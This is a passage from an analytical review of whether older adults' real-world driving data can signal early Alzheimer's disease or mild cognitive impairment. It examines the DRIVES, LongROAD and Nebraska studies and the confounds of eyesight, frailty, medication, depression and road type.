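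Independent replication has barely begun. At the University of Michigan, Uysal, Rudraraju and colleagues (2025), in *Trip‐Based Measures of Naturalistic Driving*, compared 30 people with amyloid and 30 without, using about 85 trips from each person. A comparison of this size has only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a true difference as large as the difference in jerk that Bayat found. Kumar, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the straightness of driving between senior drivers*, studied 20 people with amyloid and 20 without, who drove their own cars around a fixed course. The fixed course removes differences in route, but the sample is even smaller.

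Comparing drivers with their own past deals better with the age gap. In *Driving Behavior as a Functional Biomarker of Preclinical Alzheimer Disease*, Wisch, Morris and colleagues (2025) did this for 46 DRIVES participants whose scans had turned from negative to positive. They lined up the participants' records by the date their scans turned positive and looked for a point at which each person's trips away from home changed.

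### Mild cognitive impairment

The most prominent study of MCI also comes from DRIVES and appeared in *Neurology* in November 2025. Neuroscience News reprints its abstract in *The Way You Drive Might Signal Mild Cognitive Impairment*. The study compared 56 drivers with MCI to 242 with normal cognition, using up to 40 months of driving data. At the start, the groups were similar in age, sex, race, APOE ε4 status and most driving behaviour.

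The printed slopes, which adjust for age, sex, race, education and APOE ε4, do not support the main finding stated in the abstract, that drivers with MCI cut back more over time.

| Change per month (95% confidence interval) | MCI | Normal cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Trips | −0.501 (−0.923 to −0.083) | −0.523 (−0.709 to −0.337) |
| Night trips | −0.334 (−0.675 to 0.001) | −0.339 (−0.480 to −0.197) |
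| Random entropy | −0.008 (−0.016 to −0.001) | −0.014 (−0.017 to −0.011) |

Taken literally, both groups lost trips at almost the same rate, and the number of different destinations fell faster among the unimpaired drivers. Each row also carries a p-value below 0.001, which cannot refer to the difference between the two columns. For trips, that difference is 0.022, and its standard error is roughly

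$$\sqrt{0.21^2 + 0.09^2} \approx 0.23$$

so the difference is about a tenth of its standard error, which is indistinguishable from zero.

A labelling error could explain the contradiction. Results from this kind of model usually include the slope for a reference group, here the unimpaired drivers, and the *extra* slope for the other group. If the MCI column contains the extra slope, drivers with MCI lost 0.523 + 0.501 = 1.02 trips a month, about twice as many as unimpaired drivers, which fits the abstract's conclusion. The p-values would then have to describe the unimpaired drivers' decline, because an extra slope of −0.501 with a standard error of 0.21 gives a p-value of about 0.02.

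This is a guess that nothing in the abstract confirms. If the printed figures are correct, both groups make about 20 fewer trips a month after 40 months, whereas under the alternative reading drivers with MCI make 41 fewer. The printed slopes give no evidence that MCI speeds up the decline.

The slopes might also look alike because some people stop driving, even if MCI does affect how people drive. WashU Medicine's *Subtle cognitive decline precedes end to driving for older adults* describes DRIVES research on people who gave up driving. Once someone stops, there are no more trips to analyse, so an MCI group's later months of data probably come from the people who are coping best.

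Unimpaired drivers' monthly trip count also fell, by about half a trip each month, or about six trips over a year. Cutting back is evidently ordinary in this age group, so a falling trip count is weak evidence of impairment by itself.

Chen and colleagues reported much the same analysis in a conference abstract, with 56 drivers who had MCI and 265 who did not. They also described steeper declines in the drivers with MCI, along with fewer speeding events and slightly more hard cornering. But they used the same cohort, and very probably the same 56 drivers, so this is not a replication.

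It is also unclear from the published abstracts when the drivers developed MCI. The press release on Neuroscience News refers to people who "had developed" it, while ScienceAlert's *Your Driving Choices Could Be Hiding Signs of Future Cognitive Decline* describes them as already diagnosed. The conference abstract lists them by diagnosis when it describes enrolment, which suggests that they had MCI from the start. However, Awesome Capital's *Driving Patterns May Signal Early Cognitive Trouble* (2025), a repost of a medical news report, gives 39 months of follow-up for the MCI group and 32 for the others. Longer follow-up provides more chances to receive a diagnosis, so this is weak evidence that they developed MCI later.

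If the drivers already had MCI at enrolment, they drove much like everyone else at first despite their impairment, and their records gave no advance warning of it. If they developed MCI later, their driving might have changed beforehand, but the team would need to align each record with the date of diagnosis to show this. Either way, the abstract does not support the claim on Neuroscience News that driving reveals decline years before diagnosis.

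### How well driving separated the MCI group

In the *Neurology* study, four driving measures (trips of 5 to 10 miles, speeding, variety of destinations and maximum distance) distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.82 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.89). Adding demographics, APOE ε4 and cognitive scores raised the AUC to 0.87 (0.81 to 0.93).

Published accounts disagree about how well the model without driving data performed. Awesome Capital reports an AUC of 0.73 (0.66 to 0.80), while the press release reports 76% "accuracy", a figure that Practical Neurology's *Driving Patterns May Reveal Early Cognitive Decline* (2025) repeats. The 76% is probably an AUC of 0.76, since the press release also calls the AUCs of 0.82 and 0.87 accuracy. It is unclear whether the difference comes from a rounding or transcription error or from a slightly different model. The 0.73 is better documented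 because it is correctly labelled and comes with an interval. The 0.76 falls well inside that interval, and the choice between them hardly affects the conclusion.

Calling an AUC "accuracy" is more misleading. ScienceAlert, for example, reports that driving data correctly identified people with MCI 82% of the time, but an AUC of 0.82 does not mean that. In this sample, a model that classified all 298 drivers as normal would be right 81% of the time without identifying anyone with MCI.

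Driving seems to add information, since the AUC rose by 0.11 or 0.14, depending on which figure is right. But it is unclear where so much information comes from. An AUC of 0.82 requires the groups to differ by about 1.3 standard deviations on the combined driving score, yet they drove similarly at the start and, judging by the published slopes, changed at similar rates. The groups may have diverged more in speeding and trip distance than in the three measures with published slopes. The model may also fit peculiarities of these 298 people, and the team acknowledge that they had no outside sample to test it on.

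Some of the link between driving and the diagnosis could come from how the diagnosis was made. Clinicians based it partly on the CDR, which includes a rating of how well someone manages in community life. A person who has given up most outings may get a worse rating for that reason, and the datalogger records the same withdrawal as a driving pattern. This might also help explain why driving data outperformed a model that included cognitive test scores, although those scores also contributed to the diagnosis.

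### Agreement between cohorts

As a group, people with cognitive impairment tend to drive less and stay closer to home, which supports a weak form of the first premise. The evidence comes from DRIVES, LongROAD and a study of Rhode Island drivers with mild Alzheimer's disease. Tappen and colleagues note that in LongROAD, the share of trips within 15 miles of home helped predict MCI or dementia, though age was a better predictor.

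Other evidence is weaker than it looks. *Identifying and Predicting Cognitive Decline Using Multi-Modal Sensor Data* reports that 72 impaired drivers averaged 122 miles and 46 healthy drivers averaged 141 (p = 0.027). With standard deviations of 140 and 177 miles, however, an ordinary comparison of groups this size would give a p-value of about 0.5. The published p-value probably comes from treating repeated records from the same person as independent.

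Restricted driving is not specific to Alzheimer's disease. OrthoAtlanta's *Driving Habits Provide Window Into Seniors' Brain Health* describes a study of 220 older drivers in St. Louis that linked damage to the brain's white matter with fewer trips and more repetitive routes.

Slower driving has somewhat better independent support. The Nebraska team followed 74 drivers for two three-month periods over two years. *Real-world driving digital data reliably index MCI over time* reports that the 14 with MCI drove further below the speed limit than the others. This agrees with the reduced speeding in DRIVES, which used different equipment on different roads. The main exception is in the 2020 study by Davis and colleagues, where the group with early Alzheimer's disease had a speeding rate closer to that of healthy drivers.

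It is unclear whether decline makes drivers brake hard more often or less, because the evidence conflicts both within DRIVES and between DRIVES and the Florida study. Crash records add to the disagreement. In a study described by Di and colleagues, memory-clinic patients with more amyloid had more crashes and traffic violations over the previous three years, even at amyloid levels below the usual threshold for disease. People who attend a memory clinic may already have difficulties, whereas DRIVES recruits volunteers, who may be unusually careful.

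Dataloggers may also be measuring the wrong parts of driving. Tappen and colleagues describe an Australian study in which drivers with MCI had more difficulty with junctions, roundabouts, parking, finding their way and driving straight, though not enough to justify restricting their driving. A count of hard stops captures little of this. Dataloggers may be able to measure wayfinding, however. *Characterizing Navigational Changes in Preclinical Alzheimer’s Disease* (Long, Babulal and Bayat, 2025) calculates the complexity of a route from its number of turns and how far it departs from the most direct path.

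## Vision, movement, medicines and mood

People with cognitive impairment tend to drive less and stay closer to home, but so do many people whose cognition is normal. Poor eyesight, weak legs, sleeping pills, depression and retirement can all change how someone drives. The second premise requires researchers to distinguish these causes from cognitive decline.

### Eyesight

Cataract provides some of the best evidence because researchers can check whether changes in driving reverse after surgery. *First and second eye cataract surgery and driver self-regulation among older drivers* (Agramunt, Meuleners and colleagues, 2018) followed 55 drivers in Western Australia who had cataracts in both eyes. Each driver had a datalogger for three separate weeks, one before surgery, one after the first operation and one after the second. The team counted someone as avoiding night driving only if both the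 driver's own report and the datalogger records showed it.

Before surgery, 37% of the drivers did not drive at night, compared with 22% after the first operation and 11% after the second. Avoidance of busy roads also fell, from 12.5% to 2%, but avoidance of motorways and rush hour did not change significantly. Poor cognition is unlikely to explain these results, because every driver had to score in the normal range on a short cognitive test and the main analysis adjusted for that score.

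The study had no comparison group, and only half of the 111 participants completed all three assessments. The improvement may also be partly temporary. In a longer American study cited in the paper, mileage fell at a similar rate whether or not people had surgery.

Better contrast sensitivity, the ability to distinguish an object from a similar background, went with less avoidance. The odds ratio of 0.02 looks enormous, but it applies to a full log unit, and the average improvement was only 0.11. That improvement multiplies the odds of avoidance by

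$$0.02^{0.11} \approx 0.65$$

which is a fall of about a third, whereas the odds fell by about 90% after both operations. Contrast sensitivity as measured in the clinic therefore probably explains only part of the change.

Poor eyesight can also make driving look better. In *Left Turns by Older Drivers With Vision Impairment*, Swain, McGwin and colleagues (2021) filmed 151 Alabama drivers aged 70 and over for six months. Analysts who knew nothing about the drivers' eyesight rated 473 left turns and judged 42% of them problematic, most often because the driver cut the corner. Drivers with poor contrast sensitivity had about a third of the odds of a problematic turn (odds ratio 0.36, 95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.72), although this group had only 15 drivers. Those who were slow on Part B of the Trail Making Test had about half the odds (0.51, 0.32 to 0.81). The team suggest that drivers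 who know their limits take more care. If so, a careful turn could come from a driver with poor eyesight, slower thinking or neither.

A study of MCI that uses a standard eye test to adjust for eyesight could still miss differences in vision that are linked to crashes. In *Association of Photopic and Mesopic Contrast Sensitivity in older drivers*, Owsley, Swain and colleagues (2020) tested more than 800 American drivers aged 60 and over. The quarter with the worst contrast sensitivity in dim light had 1.36 times the crash rate of the others (1.06 to 1.72), but contrast sensitivity in daylight had no significant link with crashes. *Visual Function and Driving Performance Under Different Lighting Conditions in Older Drivers* notes that clinical eye examinations concentrate on sharpness in daylight.

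### Strength, frailty, pain and sleep

In *Associations of Frailty Status with Low-Mileage Driving and Driving Cessation*, Crowe, Kannoth and colleagues (2020) used LongROAD data to study frailty, which they assessed by five signs: unintended weight loss, a weak grip, exhaustion, slow walking and low physical activity. They classed people with one or two signs as prefrail (56% of the cohort) and those with three or more as frail (3%).

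Each step up in frailty multiplied the risk of driving under 3,000 miles a year by 1.36 (1.11 to 1.65) and the risk of driving under 1,865 miles by 2.38 (1.63 to 3.46). Because the analysis adjusted for sex, eyesight and memory, this is fairly good evidence that physical decline can reduce mileage by itself. But only 179 of the 2,807 people drove under 3,000 miles, and only 50 drove under 1,865.

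Prefrail drivers also stopped driving at about four times the rate of drivers who were not frail, though the estimate is imprecise because only 27 people had stopped. The number who had stopped rose to 73 of 2,986 by the end of the fifth year, according to *Frailty and poor physical functioning as risk factors for driving cessation*.

Tappen and colleagues cite another LongROAD analysis, in which a substantial proportion of drivers with poor physical performance reported more self-regulation. That finding is weaker evidence than datalogger mileage because it relies on drivers' own accounts.

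The same problem applies to pain. In *ACHES AND PAINS*, Barrett and Michael (2022) surveyed 3,441 Floridians aged 50 and over and found that those in more pain restricted their driving more often. The survey ran from December 2020 to March 2021, when the pandemic was also changing how people drove. *Relationship Between Driving Habits and Health-Related Quality of Life* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2019) reports a link between fatigue and reduced driving in LongROAD. The cohort's questionnaires also covered pain and sleep disturbance (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2026), so researchers could compare the answers with datalogger records.

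Sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, is easy to miss. In an article from WashU Medicine, sleep specialist Brendan Lucey estimates that 30 to 50% of older adults have a mild form, often without daytime sleepiness. He warns that eight more interruptions an hour could significantly affect driving. Driving studies probably include many people with undiagnosed apnoea as healthy controls.

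### Medicines and depression

The American Geriatrics Society lists medicines that older people should generally avoid, including many sleeping pills, some antidepressants and older antihistamines. In *Potentially Inappropriate Medication Use and Hard Braking Events in Older Drivers*, Xue, Chihuri and colleagues (2021) found that 542 of 2,932 LongROAD drivers took at least one of these medicines. They counted hard braking events of at least 0.4 g over 66 million miles.

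Drivers on a listed medicine had 10% more hard braking events per mile (95% confidence interval 1 to 20%). The difference was 6% for those on one such medicine (−3 to 17%) and 24% for those on two or more (2 to 51%). This pattern is consistent with the medicines being responsible. But people who take more medicines also tend to be more ill, and the analysis adjusted only for race, marital status and whether someone lived in an urban area.

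For one driver, a 10% increase adds only about one event a year. LongROAD drivers averaged about 8,900 miles a year, and those not on a listed medicine had 1.13 events per 1,000 miles, or about ten a year.

Isom, Baird and colleagues (2024) analysed the first year of LongROAD records in *Association of Depression and Antidepressant Use With Driving Behaviors in Older Adults*. About 22% of drivers took an antidepressant, and 6% had depressive symptoms above a questionnaire's cut-off. Drivers on antidepressants had 22% more hard braking events per mile (10 to 34%), but depressive symptoms were not significantly associated with hard braking.

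Drivers with depressive symptoms who took an antidepressant drove 2,903 fewer miles a year than drivers who had no symptoms and took no antidepressant. Those who took one but had no symptoms drove 1,577 fewer, while those with untreated symptoms drove about as much as the comparison group. Someone whose antidepressant works may no longer have symptoms, so the study cannot separate the effect of the drug from that of the illness it treats.

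The DRIVES study of depression had different results. Babulal and colleagues compared 85 drivers with major depression to 310 without it, using records from July 2021 to December 2023.

| Average change per month | Depression | No depression |
|---|---|---|
| Hard braking events per trip | +0.00032 | +0.00007 |
| Days driven | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Trips of 1 to 5 miles | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| Different destinations | +0.34 | −0.27 |
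| Greatest distance from home | +31 km | +8 km |

Hard braking increased nearly five times as fast in the group with depression, but it started near zero. At about 110 trips a month, the difference after a year is roughly one extra hard stop every three months.

The wider driving space could help distinguish depression from MCI, since people with MCI tend to stay closer to home. But an increase of 31 km a month is about 370 km a year, so a few long holidays may account for much of it. The team had also predicted that drivers with depression would visit fewer destinations, but found that they visited more and interpreted the increase as part of a riskier pattern of driving.

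The link between depression and hard braking remained after the team adjusted for antidepressants, and also after adjusting for all potentially impairing medicines. The two studies defined depression differently, which may explain why this result seems to contradict LongROAD. DRIVES accepted a clinician's diagnosis, so someone whose treatment was working could still count as depressed. LongROAD counted only current symptoms, so the same person would count as an antidepressant user without depression. The average symptom score in the DRIVES depression group was 8.4, below the study's threshold of 10.

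Depression can also affect the diagnosis of MCI. In the DRIVES study, 53% of the people with depression had a CDR above 0, compared with 22% of the others, although the two groups' cognitive test scores did not differ significantly. Babulal's team argue that depression can raise the CDR by itself, which is plausible because the rating covers hobbies and community life, and depression can reduce both. A study that relies on the CDR could therefore misclassify some depressed people as cognitively impaired.

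Depression and MCI also often occur together. Chen and colleagues, who trained a model to identify major depression from driving records, cite a meta-analysis in which about 32% of people with MCI had depressive symptoms. A useful check would be to run a model for detecting MCI on people with depression but normal cognition and see how many it flags.

### Causes outside the body

In the Australian cataract study, retired people had 5.6 times the odds of self-regulating their driving (1.1 to 27.7) after adjustment for age, cognition and other illnesses. But Agramunt and colleagues counted anyone who did not drive in rush hour as self-regulating, and retired people may not drive then because they have no commute.

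Xue and colleagues also found that unmarried drivers had 21% more hard braking events per mile than married drivers, about twice the excess linked with the listed medicines. The reason is unclear. Widowhood could increase or reduce driving. A woman whose husband did most of the driving may start driving much more, while a man who used to take his wife to appointments may drive much less.

Other events would leave different patterns:

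- If a spouse takes over the driving, trips may fall suddenly with no change in the person's ability.
- Caring for a sick relative may add many trips to the same address, which raises the trip count but can lower destination entropy.
- A rise in fuel prices affects everyone in an area at about the same time, so a comparison with other local drivers could reveal it.
- A house move changes the distance to every familiar destination at once.

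LongROAD's entry rules reduced some of these problems. According to *Motor Vehicle Crash Risk in Older Adult Drivers With Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder*, participants could not have plans to leave the area within five years and had to do about 80% of their driving in one car. These rules make the data easier to interpret, but a score for the general public would also have to work for people who move house or share cars.

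### A driver who stops going out at night

Suppose a 76-year-old woman used to drive after dark about eight times a month and stopped last autumn. At least five explanations are plausible.

| Explanation | Clue in the driving record | Further data |
|---|---|---|
| Cataract | She avoids the dark at any hour, so her 5 p.m. trips stop in December and her 8 p.m. trips resume in June | An eye test in dim light and with glare; whether night trips resume after surgery |
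| Low mood | Daytime social trips fall too | A depression questionnaire; whether driving recovers with treatment |
| New medicine | The change starts soon after the prescription | Pharmacy records; whether driving recovers after a doctor changes the dose |
| MCI | The change is gradual, and she also visits fewer new places by day | Repeated cognitive tests; an interview with someone who knows her well |
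| A club that closed | Only the trips to one address on one evening stop | Her own account |

The seasonal clue could show whether she avoids driving in the dark or just has less to do in the evening. It would not distinguish cataract from MCI, because someone with MCI may also avoid driving in the dark.

*Visual Function and Driving Performance Under Different Lighting Conditions in Older Drivers* estimates that about one in three older drivers restricts or gives up night driving because of glare and similar problems. The evidence linking low mood or antidepressant use to reduced night driving is weaker. Isom and colleagues found no significant link between either and the share of trips taken at night after adjusting for age, sex, race and education. The slopes published from DRIVES do not clearly show that drivers with MCI lose night trips faster.

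Finding one cause does not rule out the others. *Driver self-regulation and depressive symptoms in cataract patients awaiting surgery* reports more depressive symptoms among patients who restricted their driving. The restriction may have lowered their mood, in which case a depression questionnaire would detect a real problem but miss the cataract that led to it. The easiest step is to ask the woman why she stopped, which would probably be enough if the club had closed.

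### General function or cognition

Sensitivity to many causes of decline, such as cataract, frailty and sedating medicines, is a strength in a measure of general function, and doctors can often treat the cause. Retirement or the closure of a social club still confounds the measure, because it changes driving without any loss of ability.

For a test of cognitive impairment, the same sensitivity is a lack of specificity, and a study can easily underestimate the problem if it leaves out people with other conditions. Suppose a model wrongly flags 10% of healthy drivers and 40% of drivers who have cataract but normal cognition. A study that excludes people with cataract would report a specificity of 90%. If a quarter of the cognitively normal drivers in ordinary use have cataract, the true figure is

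$$0.75 \times 90\% + 0.25 \times 60\% = 82.5\%$$

and the share of unimpaired people wrongly flagged rises from 10% to 17.5%.

The main studies differ in which causes they adjusted for and whom they excluded.

| Study | Adjusted for or included in the model | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Agramunt and colleagues, cataract | Age, sex, marital status, retirement, other illnesses, cognition | Dementia, Parkinson's disease, other significant eye disease |
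| Crowe and colleagues, frailty | Sex, eyesight, memory and other factors | Significant cognitive impairment |
| Xue and colleagues, medicines | Race, marital status, urban or rural home | Significant cognitive impairment |
| Babulal and colleagues, depression | Age, sex, race, education, number of illnesses, medicines | Earlier memory impairment unrelated to depression |
| Di and colleagues, MCI and dementia | Age, sex, race, education | Significant cognitive impairment or Parkinson's disease at the start |
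| Tappen and colleagues, pre-MCI and MCI | Driving measures only | Anyone who failed tests of vision, hearing, limb strength or flexibility |

The Florida team's entry tests make poor eyesight or weakness less likely to explain the difference between its groups. But they also mean the results cannot show how the model would score someone with a cataract or a weak leg.

LongROAD has better data for answering that question. Li and colleagues describe in-person tests of cognitive, motor and perceptual function every other year, and the cohort also has data on mood and medicines. Di's model used none of this information. The team could use it to check whether people the model wrongly flags are more likely to be frail, depressed or on sedating medicines than those it correctly clears.

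## Route, road type and traffic

Two people with the same health and skill will have different driving records if one lives beside a busy ring road and the other in a quiet suburb. The second premise therefore requires researchers to separate the effects of decline from those of a driver's surroundings, as well as from those of other illnesses. Surroundings are harder to account for than cataract or medicines because drivers partly choose where and when they drive, and decline can change those choices.

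### How surroundings change the measures

Road type can greatly affect how often drivers brake hard. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) counted hard braking by cars using Google's navigation in California and Virginia in September 2025. In California, the average was about 3 events per 100 miles on local roads and 0.3 on motorways. By those averages, someone who switched from local roads to motorways would brake hard about 90% less often per mile without driving any better.

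A single junction can affect the rate of hard braking more than the type of road does. At one merge between two Californian motorways, where joining and leaving traffic has to cross within about 100 metres, the rate was more than 70 times the state's motorway average. Driving those 100 metres therefore produces about as many hard-braking events as driving 7 km of ordinary motorway.

Google's team want to use hard braking to find dangerous roads, while ageing researchers use it to assess drivers. Assessing roads has an advantage because many people drive on each stretch, so their habits largely average out. Most people drive the same few routes repeatedly, so the effects of those roads do not average out in the same way when researchers assess a driver.

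Changes to traffic signals can also affect how often drivers brake hard. *Framework for Highway Traffic Profiling using Connected Vehicle Data* (2022) describes a junction in Indiana where drivers could turn left either on a green arrow or through gaps in the oncoming traffic. After engineers limited left turns to the green arrow, hard braking fell by 14%. This change is larger than the 10% excess linked with potentially unsuitable medicines in LongROAD, although the two figures aren't directly comparable because the Indiana change affected only one junction. A driver who used that junction every day would still have appeared to improve.

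Road design can also determine whether a difference between drivers is visible. Carr, Wisch and colleagues (2023), in *Road Diets Impact on Driving Behavior Among Older Adults*, studied 60 drivers with normal cognition on three stretches of road in St. Louis, before and after the city converted some traffic lanes to other uses. Drivers with preclinical Alzheimer's disease drove more slowly than the others before the change, but the two groups' speeds did not differ significantly afterwards.

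Route cannot easily explain the original gap because everyone drove on the same roads. Carr's team also found that attention partly explained speed before the change but not after it. A plausible reason is that drivers can choose their speed on wide roads but all have to drive at much the same pace on narrow ones. However, finding no significant difference among 60 people does not show that the gap disappeared.

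Other conditions affect the record too:

- **Congestion.** Queues lower average speed and leave fewer chances to speed, but stop-and-go traffic creates more occasions to brake.
- **Weather.** A careful driver slows down in rain and may cancel the trip if it snows.
- **Daylight and season.** In St. Louis, the sun sets at about 4.40 p.m. in early December and 8.30 p.m. in late June. Someone who always drives home at 7 p.m. makes night trips only in winter, if the study defines night by the sun. Chen and colleagues used two full years of DRIVES data in their depression study, which balances the seasons. A single 12-week recording, as in Nebraska, cannot.
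- **Region.** On local roads, Google's hard braking rate was about 3 per 100 miles in California and 2 in Virginia. Gaps like this complicate the comparison of Rhode Island patients with St. Louis drivers.
- **Shocks.** The pandemic changed almost everyone's driving in spring 2020. If a study recorded all its drivers over the same months, comparing groups removes much of the shock. If it recorded them in different years, the shock can look like decline or recovery.

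### A worked example: two drivers and two kinds of road

Suppose driver A lives in a city and driver B lives near a motorway.

| | Share of miles in the city | Hard brakes per 100 city miles | Share of miles on motorways | Hard brakes per 100 motorway miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver A | 90% | 4 | 10% | 0.5 |
| Driver B | 30% | 5 | 70% | 0.6 |

Their overall rates per 100 miles are

$$A: 0.9 \times 4 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 3.65$$

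$$B: 0.3 \times 5 + 0.7 \times 0.6 = 1.92$$

A brakes hard less often than B on both kinds of road, yet A's overall rate is nearly twice B's. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. It occurs because city driving involves about eight times as much hard braking as motorway driving, and A does three times as much city driving as B. The gap between road types is realistic, since Google's Californian figures differ by a factor of ten.

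Standardisation corrects the comparison by applying the same mix of roads to both drivers. With 60% city and 40% motorway miles, A's rate is 2.6 and B's is 3.24. B's rate is now higher, as it would be with any common mix.

But the corrected comparison needs a lot of data. If hard brakes occur independently, each driver would have to cover about 3,600 city miles before the difference between 4 and 5 hard brakes per 100 city miles reached twice its standard error. At LongROAD's average of 762 miles a month, B would need almost 16 months to drive that far in the city.

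### Route as confound and mediator

Hard braking can differ between impaired and unimpaired drivers through at least three causal paths:

1. Decline weakens control of the car, which changes how often the driver brakes hard.
2. Decline leads the driver to choose different roads, which changes how often hard braking is necessary.
3. The driver's home determines which roads are nearby, which also changes how often hard braking is necessary.

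On the second path, route is a mediator, meaning that decline affects the measure through it. On the third, route is a confound if impaired and unimpaired drivers live in different kinds of places, which could easily happen by chance in a study with only a dozen or so impaired drivers.

The roads a person drives on reflect both their neighbourhood and whether they have started avoiding difficult roads. Adjusting for the roads driven removes the influence of neighbourhood, but it also removes any sign of this avoidance. Without the adjustment, both remain in the data.

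There is good reason to think the second path matters. Davis and colleagues cite evidence that drivers with Alzheimer's disease shift towards daytime, good weather, light traffic and residential streets. In *Impact of cognitive impairment on driving behaviour and route choices*, Derafshi, Babulal and Bayat (2024) looked for a similar narrowing in the routes DRIVES participants took to their most common destination. They divided the map into cells of about 1 km and treated trips through different sequences of cells as different routes.

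Over two years, the 230 unimpaired drivers used an average of 6.5 routes and the 16 with cognitive impairment used 3.7. After the team adjusted for how often each person made the trip, the p-value for the difference was 0.0061, just below their threshold of 0.00625 for eight tests. Before the adjustment, it was 0.017, above the threshold.

The impaired group's exact average, 3.714 routes, is also impossible for 16 people, because each person's number of routes must be whole, but it is possible for 14. The p-value is so close to the threshold that adding or removing one person could push it over. The team also did not consider whether people lived in urban or rural areas, and someone whose village has only one road out has few routes to choose from.

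In the same study, about 17% of unimpaired drivers' trips to new destinations met the team's definition of risky, compared with 10% of their trips to the most common destination. For impaired drivers, the figures were 21% and 7%. The two groups did not differ significantly on either type of trip. A driver who stopped going to new places could therefore have a safer-looking record without any change in skill.

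Avoidance can also make a record look worse. Suppose a woman has driver A's rates on each kind of road and splits her miles equally between city and motorway, which gives her 2.25 hard brakes per 100 miles. She then begins to find merging stressful and gives up most motorway driving, so that 90% of her miles are in the city. Her rate rises by 62% to 3.65, although she controls the car as well as before. The rise is a sign of self-regulation and should not be read as clumsy braking. Moving to a flat in the city centre could produce the same rise.

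Comparing people only on the same roads can make impairment look less serious than it is. If the least able impaired drivers have given up motorways, for example, the impaired drivers who still use them are more capable than impaired drivers as a whole.

Whether to adjust depends on the question:

| Question | Adjust for the roads driven? | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Has decline changed this person's driving in any way? | No | Drivers whose homes have similar roads nearby |
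| Has control of the car got worse? | Yes | Braking or steering on the same kind of road in similar traffic |
| Has the driver begun to avoid difficult roads? | No, because road choice is the outcome | Roads used, relative to those available near home |

Drivers may avoid difficult roads as their abilities decline, so early detection should usually count this avoidance as a possible sign of decline. Adjusting for the roads around a driver's home, rather than the roads they use, removes much of the effect of where they live without removing the avoidance. This works less well if people move because they are declining, for example to a retirement community near their children.

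### Rates per mile and road maps

Dividing events by distance is the simplest remedy, but it does not help with drivers A and B, whose rates are already per mile. Some studies do not divide by distance at all. Tappen and colleagues, for example, count hard braking and hard turns per trip, although their model includes trip distance as a separate variable. The model also includes average speed, which partly reflects road type, because a trip averaging 90 km/h must have used fast roads.

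Researchers can match each recorded position to a road map, then look up the road's type and speed limit. This lets them standardise the data and makes speed easier to interpret, since 50 km/h is normal on a city street but far too slow on a motorway. The Nebraska finding that drivers with MCI drove further below the speed limit is therefore more convincing than a difference in average speed would be.

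Matching readings to a map is less reliable when the data are sparse, since a car can pass several junctions between two of the 30-second readings in DRIVES. A map also doesn't show a broken-down lorry ahead or rain. Researchers could add traffic and weather records, but each addition divides the data further. Four types of road, two levels of traffic and two kinds of weather make 16 combinations, so LongROAD's average of 3.8 hard braking events a month would average about one every four months in each.

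### Comparing like situations: the Nebraska video study

Researchers can also compare drivers only in similar situations. Hasan, Basulto-Elias and colleagues did this in *Driving as a Diagnostic Tool* (2025), using video from the Nebraska cohort. They started with about 8,700 hours of recordings, of which 74% were usable, and kept only drives on the roads around Omaha that participants used most. This left 69 drivers: 34 with normal cognition and a combined group of 26 with MCI and 9 with dementia.

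They then cut the drives into stretches of up to 500 metres and compared freeway interchanges, where drivers join or leave a fast road, with steady driving on an interstate. A neural network already trained on many images converted each clip into 6,144 numbers. The team compressed these to between 50 and 200 numbers and trained a second model to classify the clips as coming from normal or impaired drivers.

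To test the model on new people, the researchers held out five drivers, trained it on the rest, and repeated this three times with different drivers. Average accuracy was 69.8% at interchanges and 52.2% on interstates. The paper's headline figure of 72.3% is the best held-out result rather than the average.

The team conclude that driving at interchanges reveals more about decline because it requires quick decisions. This is plausible and fits the view that routine driving hides decline, but the evidence is weaker than the 18-point gap suggests.

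The three tests covered at most 15 held-out drivers. A proportion near 70% measured on 15 people has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, far more than the published ±2.5.

Second, the paper reports what share of the model's "impaired" labels were right and what share of the impaired drivers' clips it identified. Together with the accuracy, these figures imply that about 59% of the test clips came from impaired drivers. Labelling every clip "impaired" would therefore have scored about 59% rather than 50%, which is higher than the model's accuracy on interstates and only about 11 points below its accuracy at interchanges.

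Third, the team chose these two situations because they gave the strongest contrast. Their published procedure ranks situations using every driver's clips and diagnosis before holding out any drivers for testing, so the test drivers' data influenced which situations ranked highest.

The method also controls for route less fully than it seems to. The interchange clips came from 632 different stretches of road, and Hasan's team required only a minimum number of drives from each group on each stretch. If impaired drivers used some interchanges more than others, the model's predictions could partly reflect location. They could also reflect the time of day or the amount of traffic, which drivers choose. The team acknowledge that the data may not cover night driving, bad weather or heavy traffic, where impaired drivers might have the most trouble.

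An earlier model, which the team use as a benchmark, reached 68.6% on the same cohort by combining driving summaries with demographic, sleep and other data. Driving summaries alone reached 55.9%. The video model came close to the combined result without using demographics, which is encouraging, but the two analyses used different sets of drivers.

### Each driver as their own baseline

Comparing people with their own past avoids having to find drivers who live in similar places. Suppose a measure for driver $i$ at time $t$ is the sum of four parts:

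$$y_{it} = a_i + r_{it} + s_t + d_{it}$$

Here $a_i$ covers everything stable about the driver, including temperament and home area, $r_{it}$ is the effect of the roads used at that time, $s_t$ is the effect of season and other shared conditions, and $d_{it}$ is the effect of decline. The change between two recordings is

$$y_{i2} - y_{i1} = (r_{i2} - r_{i1}) + (s_2 - s_1) + (d_{i2} - d_{i1})$$

Comparing drivers with their own earlier driving helps greatly because it cancels out stable differences between people, which are large. When Liu and colleagues plotted DRIVES drivers by their speed, acceleration, trip duration and turning, the points clustered by person and barely separated by cognitive status. They attribute this to long-practised habits, but the roads each person usually drives could produce the same clusters.

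When drivers are compared with their own earlier records, a house move, a new traffic signal or a difference in season can look like decline. Repeating the recording at the same time of year helps control for season, and subtracting the average change among other local drivers helps control for anything that affects everyone. The comparison also needs a baseline from before the decline began, because a driver who already has mild cognitive impairment when the datalogger is installed may look stable.

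*Longitudinal Analysis of Driving Behavior and Cognitive Performance in Older Adults* (Lynch, Hatch and colleagues, 2025) reports on 22 Nebraska drivers who were recorded for three months, then again about five years later. Their average greatest distance from home fell from 466 miles to about 161. This drop is hard to interpret because a single holiday trip can determine a driver's greatest distance for the three months, and everyone was also about five years older. Given the publication date, the pandemic probably began between the two recordings for most of them.

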